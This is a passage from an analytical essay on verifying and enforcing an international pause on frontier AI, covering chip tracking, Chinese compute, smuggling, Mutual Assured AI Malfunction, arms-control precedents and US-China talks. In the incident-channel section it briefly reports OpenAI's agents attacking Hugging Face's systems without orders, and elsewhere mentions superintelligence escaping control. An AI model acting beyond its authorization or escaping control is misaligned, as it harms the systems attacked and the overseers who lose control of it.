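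As David points out, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen. That would cost far more than MIRI's draft suggests, because the draft would let people keep using existing models. Intrusive inspections or limits on connections might allow some data centres to stay open. Rodriguez and Cox report that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Even if the real figure is several times higher, governments would save money by developing the equipment before they need it.

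### Why research is harder to check

A useful experiment may need only a handful of chips, far fewer than the thousands needed for a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Both figures fall below the thresholds in MIRI's draft, so a researcher could run banned experiments on hardware that nobody had to declare.

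Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody eventually has to test a secret researcher's ideas on a big cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors review training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which might reveal the results of secret research even if the research went unnoticed. The necessary skills are also rare. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to watch the most important. He guesses that a ban would reduce their total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative.

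Scher lists 28 possible methods and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. An insider can reveal a project that satellites can't detect, without inspectors searching anyone else. Governments could set up a reporting channel immediately. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider asylum for whistleblowers and their families. This would matter most in authoritarian countries, where informants run the greatest risks. But if nobody comes forward, inspectors can't tell whether there is nothing to report or people are too frightened to speak.

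Intelligence agencies already intercept messages and look for unusual hiring or payments, and they don't need the other government's permission. Their evidence may be hard to use, though, because making it public can expose the source.

An AI treaty could give inspectors the right to interview leading researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Interviews could begin without new technology and may expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but a well-prepared group can keep to the same story. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra check, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable.

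Searches are more intrusive. Under the same convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. An AI treaty could include a similar right, but governments may be just as reluctant to use it, particularly if a search that found nothing would embarrass them.

Scher prefers automatic checks for companies that have declared themselves. Software could read a company's code and the work it gives its AI models, and alert a human inspector only when something looked like banned research. This would protect more trade secrets than having a person read everything. Ordinary programs for reviewing code already exist, but inspectors would have to confirm that the software had checked all of the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of these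 methods for surveillance or political repression.

AI models make breaches harder to detect. As long as research depends on rare experts, a secret project has to recruit them, and any of them might talk. Once AI models can do most of the research, the project needs only chips, a capable model and perhaps a few trusted people. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, especially if models become good at AI research before governments reach an agreement. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this change is well under way, so in a few years governments may learn less from interviews and whistleblowers than they could today.

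### How chips compare with nuclear material

Critics of a treaty object that inspectors cannot check AI in the way they check a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays in one place, and instruments can detect radiation from uranium and plutonium, whereas a missing AI chip looks much like any other computer hardware. Inspectors can also measure a uranium sample's enrichment to tell whether it would be suitable for a weapon, but the same AI chip could help doctors read scans or train a forbidden model with no change to the hardware. Scher accepts much of this objection. He writes that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only part of it with a notable physical presence and it needs relatively few of them.

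Supporters reply that the supply of chips can be traced. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that auditors could use the main suppliers' records to work out how many AI chips exist, then compare the total with what each country has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Chips also wear out and become outdated, while plutonium remains usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last.

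In these respects, chips are easier to control than nuclear material, but only if governments start before they lose track of too many. Scher and Thiergart think governments would have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. The objection about reactors is therefore fairly weak against a limit on large training runs, which need many chips and a building that is hard to hide, but much stronger against a ban on research.

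### Who decides what the evidence means

Even good equipment will sometimes raise a false alarm. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened five million and wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would get five false alarms a day. A government that treated each one as a deliberate breach would soon destroy the agreement, but if it dismissed them all as faults, a cheat could pass off a real breach as a fault. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, to follow until they know whether an alarm came from an error or a violation.

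In the essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, Jerome worries more about leaders who receive good evidence and explain it away. He considers Plan A's verification system uniquely good, but notes that in the plan's own appendix on how it might fail, the problems arise even though the monitoring works. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, and officials underestimate risks because they want their own projects to succeed. Jerome proposes a standard of conduct that decision-makers would adopt before they came under pressure. It would commit them to telling the truth when it is against their interests, taking responsibility for their actions and repairing the harm they cause.

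His diagnosis is persuasive. A president who has staked his reputation on a treaty has a strong motive to believe the other side is keeping it. The remedy seems weaker, because an official who would ignore an alarm would probably ignore a promise too. Governments might do better to send the evidence automatically to people who did not negotiate the treaty, and to set a deadline for the accused country to explain it.

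## What could be done about states that stay out or break the deal

If the accused country misses its deadline or gives an explanation nobody believes, other governments could refuse to sell it chips, cut off its trade, sabotage its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Refusing to sell chips would probably keep most countries out of frontier AI for years, but not China, because it already has a great deal of compute and makes more chips every year. Sabotage might delay even China, but it could start a war.

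### From suspicion to force

A hypothetical country that never joined the pause might buy 20,000 H100s through front companies. The chips would draw about 20 megawatts, so satellites may well find the site. Running at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier table, the chips would need almost five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Other governments would have to settle any disputes about the evidence and act within that time.

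MIRI's draft treaty would bar members from supplying any non-member with AI chips, chipmaking equipment or remote use of their data centres. In an essay on countries outside the treaty, MIRI says members could also impose sanctions and visa bans on such a country and stop importing its AI services. If the country's AI project continued, members would attack it through computer networks, then seize or disable the hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it.

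Sanctions often take years to change a government's policy, but this training run takes five months. Once a holdout has the chips, only sabotage and force are likely to work in time. A coalition unwilling to use either therefore depends almost entirely on keeping chips out of the country.

A member that broke the deal might be harder to stop than a state that never joined, because it could start with far more chips. Under MIRI's draft, a country that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the others may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. But a government that left to race would be very unlikely to spend a year helping inspectors disable its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a defector with working data centres might move too quickly for anyone to intervene.

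If the United States or China broke the deal, the treaty's council could do little, since it needs the consent of both. The other power would have to act on its own.

### Why MIRI thinks a pause can work without everyone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI proposes controlling the supply of chips. It thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the deal, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

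The coalition would also try to make joining attractive. Members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The research ban would apply to members' citizens anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved to a holdout to continue banned work would risk arrest. Members would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make those developers more expensive for a holdout to hire.

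MIRI admits that one reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's caution. It also thinks members who doubted they could stop such a project might abandon the treaty and join the race. The coalition therefore has to convince both its members and the holdout that enforcement will work.

The argument is persuasive for a country with few chips. It is less so for a country that already has many. MIRI expects a holdout's chips to wear out and become obsolete, but better algorithms would let it do more with those that remain. If a holdout loses a share *d* of its chips each year and algorithms improve by a factor *g*, its effective compute changes each year by a factor of

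(1 − *d*) × *g*.

If a holdout loses 10% of its chips a year and keeps up the threefold annual improvement cited earlier, its effective compute multiplies by 2.7 each year. Even if a research ban cut the improvement to a factor of 1.3, its effective compute would still grow 17% a year, and would shrink only if it lost more than 23% of its chips annually. A holdout cut off from foreign research might well improve more slowly than a factor of 1.3, but governments could not count on chips wearing out to end its programme.

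### China's chips

China would have to be one of the coalition's founders, so its chip supply matters most if it refuses to join or later leaves. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has as much computing power as about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A tenth of China's computing power could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days.

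Some of that compute is in data centres abroad, where a coalition could cut it off. The United States has begun to do this. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration issued a rule that will hurt Chinese companies training models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

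China's own production is harder to stop. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and Epoch AI breaks its estimate down by the source of that memory.

| Memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
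| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could still produce tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else. A coalition would therefore probably gain the most from denying China memory and the equipment to make it.

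Huawei's output in 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. This gap matters much less during a pause than in a race, because companies that observe the pause aren't using their Nvidia chips to train better models, and a holdout needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run. On paper, Huawei's 2026 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, or about a month if poor software cut their efficiency to a tenth. Software is an obstacle, since DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

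The outlook also depends on how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On optimistic assumptions about memory production, that rises to 12 to 18 million in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia makes now. Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, and is developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Denying a large country chips gains time, but it also funds the domestic industry that will eventually make the denial ineffective. Export controls have already helped Huawei find customers. As Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, Huawei's expected AI chip revenue rose from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Both revenue figures are from Tom's Hardware's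 *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

### Smuggling and legal sales

Smuggling has already badly weakened American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. One likely route is through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers American prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies and relabelled goods.

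A coalition that included China should do better, because China is the biggest buyer of smuggled chips and would be helping to catch the smugglers. The coalition would still need to be much stricter than the United States has been. A small holdout that obtained 1% of the median figure would have 6,600 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to exceed MIRI's training limit in under five days, though reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take over a year.

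Legal sales can matter even more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A coalition's control over chips therefore depends on its members' willingness to give up such sales.

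### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a country already has the chips, the remaining threat is to wreck its AI project. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that any great power would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that might give the rival total dominance or escape everyone's control. Since each power would expect this, none should try to build one.

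The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies might begin by secretly corrupting a training run. If the project continued, the attacker could turn to open cyberattacks, then missile or bomb strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these stages clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

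Unlike the pause in MIRI's draft, MAIM can begin without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM could lead to a treaty, because governments are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before its rival had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, thinks striking early makes MAIM more dangerous than the nuclear stand-off. He points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy.

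*Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from MIRI, lists seven conditions for deterring a rival from building superintelligence by threatening to attack its project. The rival must be unable to build superintelligence without crossing a line that others can monitor and everyone understands. It must believe that an attack would work and that its opponent would carry it out. It must also weigh costs and benefits, and expect to lose more from the attack than it could gain from the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would also have to be secure enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing models, yet vulnerable enough for a rival government to monitor and sabotage.

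### Where to draw the line, and how to see it

Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI models build their successors without people. Few observers would mistake this for ordinary product development, but companies approach it gradually. If the share of research done by AI rose a few points a month, no particular month would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the line in the nuclear case is a nuclear attack, which nobody would miss.

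Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line need not be precise to deter rivals. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. But a vague line works best when the forbidden act is rare and its effects are obvious. It is harder to apply to automated AI research than to attacks on power grids, because every leading AI company automates a little more of its research each month in the normal course of business.

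A government would also have to know how far its rival's AI had advanced. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American analysts might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence, or they might watch the data centres and miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

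High stakes make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks losing to a rival superintelligence would be 20 times as bad as the war that an attack might cause. It would then see a reason to attack whenever it put the chance of an imminent superintelligence above 1 in 20, even if there was an almost 95% chance that the project was no immediate threat. The rival could make the same calculation and decide to strike first.

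### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is currently easy to attack. Companies can't easily move their data centres underground to protect them from bombs, and most laboratories have poor security. A powerful state could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Sabotage would probably delay a determined government rather than stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from an earlier copy after an attack. The essay on refining MAIM cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In crisis simulations its author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's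 territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that attacks would delay a rival determined to continue, though even a delay is useful to people who want more time for safety research. But the attacker would have to keep repeating the attacks while the target learned to defend itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, the scheme would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. This seems the most serious weakness, since the cheap and deniable methods would stop working first.

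Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed stages of escalation are safer than improvised ones. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect, disperse and conceal their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience and do not try to slow AI down. This approach might reduce the risk of war, but hidden and scattered data centres would make a pause much harder to verify.

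MAIM makes more sense as a way to enforce a pause than as a replacement for one. The essay on refining it suggests setting the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because inspectors can count chips. Governments would then be less likely to attack by mistake, but they would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power's data centre if inspectors found a violation.

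### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Countries have cheated on or abandoned earlier limits on weapons, and some benefited more than others. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no inspections or binding treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined, carried out four tests in Algeria in 1960 and 1961, and Soviet leaders later cited them as a reason to resume their own.

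The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded its first device two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons. So many tests take months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on them while the negotiations continued. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin its own large atmospheric series. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

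The Soviet Union gained a lead of several months in atmospheric testing and learned a lot about very large bombs. These gains didn't overturn the military balance, because the United States had about 22,000 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 2,500. Two years later, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

This case supports the critics' fear that one side might prepare in secret and restart when it chooses. It also shows how a holdout, in this case an American ally, can give another country an excuse to leave. A few months' lead might be decisive in AI because of recursive self-improvement, whereas the Soviet Union's lead in nuclear testing did not help it conduct its next tests ten times faster. But AI companies that had kept their chips and staff could also restart more quickly than the American test programme did, so the side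 taken by surprise might respond within days.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, which the United States had already given up in 1969. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then enlarged its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. By the late 1980s, the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

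The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but didn't know how large the Soviet weapons programme was. They learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

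A great power broke a ban for almost two decades, on an enormous scale, and hid most of what it was doing. This is a bad precedent for a ban on AI research. The precedent matters less for limits on large training runs, because they are harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

The Soviet Union got little from its secret biological weapons program. It never used the weapons in a major war, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter it. The program most clearly harmed the Soviet Union's own citizens, in Sverdlovsk. A secret AI project might likewise be most dangerous to the country that ran it, but a successful one could produce something far more useful than anthrax. AI models can also help to build their successors, whereas stockpiling anthrax did not make the next batch more powerful.

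### How well the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has a better record. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bans them for all other members. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and then joined. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while members, but neither built a bomb.

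Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, although a few outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on American protection, found the weapons too expensive or gave in to pressure. Still, it gave governments inspections, a shared rule and a reason to act together against states that broke that rule.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can treat countries that seek forbidden technology. But severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006 or building dozens more, and it seems to have gained the protection from attack that it wanted. Iran has faced sanctions, sabotage and, in June 2025, Israeli and American bombing. These delayed its programme, but Israel and America did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, as they would if they attacked China or Russia.

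A ban on superintelligence would require more of the strongest countries than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because the United States and China would have to give up the technology. It might also have to succeed every time, because a single misaligned superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, whereas the world has lived with nine nuclear powers because each can deter the others. Four countries (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) have built their first nuclear weapons since 1970, an average of one every 14 years. An AI treaty with the same record might last through a pause of a few years, or even the ten-year delay in Plan A, but it would be much less likely to survive the several decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

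## Whether the United States and China could reach a deal

No treaty can begin until the United States and China both sign it. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow its own companies. The main obstacle is that China is behind. A freeze would keep it there, but the United States would have little reason to sign a deal that let China catch up.

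### What each government would gain and lose

A deal would give both governments some protection against an AI that nobody can control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named "weaponization and runaway AI" as the two main risks for the leaders to discuss in May, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. American companies could use part of their lead for safety work without worrying that a Chinese company would overtake them. China would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which matters a lot to a country with perhaps an eighth of the world's AI compute.

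A deal would take away some of the United States' freedom to extend its lead, and China's chance to overtake it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent calls the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which quotes him, adds that China's latest Five-Year Plan relies heavily on using AI across the economy. A limit on frontier training would do little damage to that plan at first, because factories and hospitals could go on adopting existing models, so China would probably lose more strategically than economically.

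Some Chinese experts also distrust arms control itself. The Townhall columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### The state visit and the incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Amodei published his call for a slower pace twelve days before Trump and Xi's next summit, in Washington. China's foreign ministry responded by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay was easy for the ministry to criticize because it also spoke of keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies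 "as large as possible".

Trump also showed little interest in a deal. In mid-September he called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". On the day of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The Trump-Xi summit on 24 September produced two results on AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts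 thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The incident channel could be useful in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents attacked Chinese computer systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's, American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. But neither government will learn from the channel what the other is training, and the channel doesn't limit anything. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit anything either. The two countries signed a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, but they had already been negotiating about tests for five years.

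### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs.

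Bessent gave a narrower account, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Bessent said the new understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

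China's own record mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi's only sentence on AI says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". His administration now uses that term for all AI, so he may not have meant ASI.

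The three accounts are compatible, because official records often leave out what the leaders have not settled. But nobody has published a text defining the guardrails, so for now they are an intention that one president has announced. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. If it includes AI guardrails, Trump's claim will look much stronger.

### Officials, advisers and companies in China

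What the Chinese government has done and what Xi has said on record are clearer evidence of Beijing's policy than one Chinese expert's opinion. China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. In September it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber risks from frontier models and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. That common ground is about which dangers exist, and no official Chinese document has endorsed a slowdown as the remedy.

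The most striking warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. According to jacquesthibs, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" (or "intelligence burst", a milder translation some Chinese readers prefer) AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, which could endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than the Party's. It is probably a sign that Party members may now discuss the danger openly, which they would have to do before the Party changed its policy.

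Chinese advisers were blunter in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays about slowing down. Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) summarises their remarks from a South China Morning Post report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than a handful of company chiefs. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

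These men advise the government but do not speak for it. Xie does not mention the dispute about slowing down in the Xinhua report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026).

The rejection was also less complete than the headlines suggested. Gao would restrict systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives, and a self-improving AI might well do both. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for innovation. Regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and that can take years. If China applied that standard to frontier models, it could delay them longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

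Chinese companies are pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Its co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical route to human-level AI, but also a source of new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. Six days after Amodei's September essay, CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) described "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers at leading Chinese universities and technology companies. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they would see what they would lose by halting more clearly than the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

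### Why a freeze suits the leader and catching up suits the follower

An American lead of about eight months makes the terms of a deal hard to agree on. If both countries stop where they are, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts, but if China may continue until it catches up, the United States gives up its lead.

An illustrative calculation suggests when this should prevent a deal. Suppose that without a deal, the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. As in the earlier example of a one-sided pause, each country values a safe outcome at 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if the other does, and a catastrophe at 0. Racing is then worth

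0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.63

to the United States, and 0.42 to China. Now suppose that a deal halves the risk to 15% and leaves the United States with a chance *p* of coming first when development resumes. The deal is worth 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5*p*) to the United States and 0.85 × (1 − 0.5*p*) to China, and each should sign if this is more than it expects from racing. A permanent freeze would put *p* near 100%. Letting China draw level would put it near 50%.

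| Assumptions | Lowest *p* the United States would accept | Highest *p* China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A deal cuts the risk from 30% to 15% | 48% | 100% |
| A deal cuts the risk from 5% to 2.5% | 75% | 83% |
| Low risk, and failed talks start a trade war that costs the United States 0.03 and China 0.05 | 69% | 93% |
| Low risk, and the American chance without a deal has fallen to 60% | 56% | 64% |
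| Low risk, and the American chance without a deal has risen to 90% | 85% | 93% |

If both governments think the danger is great, either a freeze or a tie is better for both than racing. If they think it is small, neither will be acceptable, and negotiators will have to find terms that leave the balance almost unchanged. So the deadlock depends less on the size of the American lead than on how frightened the two governments are. Trump's "hoax" remark and Gao's "development is paramount" suggest that neither government is very frightened yet. An alarming incident, or more articles like the one in *Qiushi*, could do more to bring about a deal than clever drafting.

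The calculation leaves out cheating, which would make any deal worth less to both sides. It also treats the lead as a single quantity, but China could match the quality of American models while the United States kept far more chips to run them on. Plan A's shared ceiling on capability would probably have this effect, and it may be one of the few ways to reach an outcome between a freeze and a tie.

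### Goldstein and Salib's threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal that would put it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and use that threat to obtain a deal that limits the pace of development in both countries.

A threat of this kind makes refusing a deal more damaging. In the table, the threat of a trade war that would hurt both countries widens the range of acceptable terms from 8 percentage points to 24. But it does not make second place more attractive, so without some prospect of catching up, China would sign under pressure and leave when the pressure eased.

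Throttling could mean cutting off chips or cutting trade more widely, and China could respond to either. Chips are the more obvious target because they affect AI directly, but the threat is weaker than it was. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own supply. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had already argued that China did not want the chips Washington was offering. A wider trade war would hurt China more than a chip cutoff would, but China could hold back rare earths and other critical minerals. The September fact sheet shows that the United States was still trying to restore normal shipments of these minerals.

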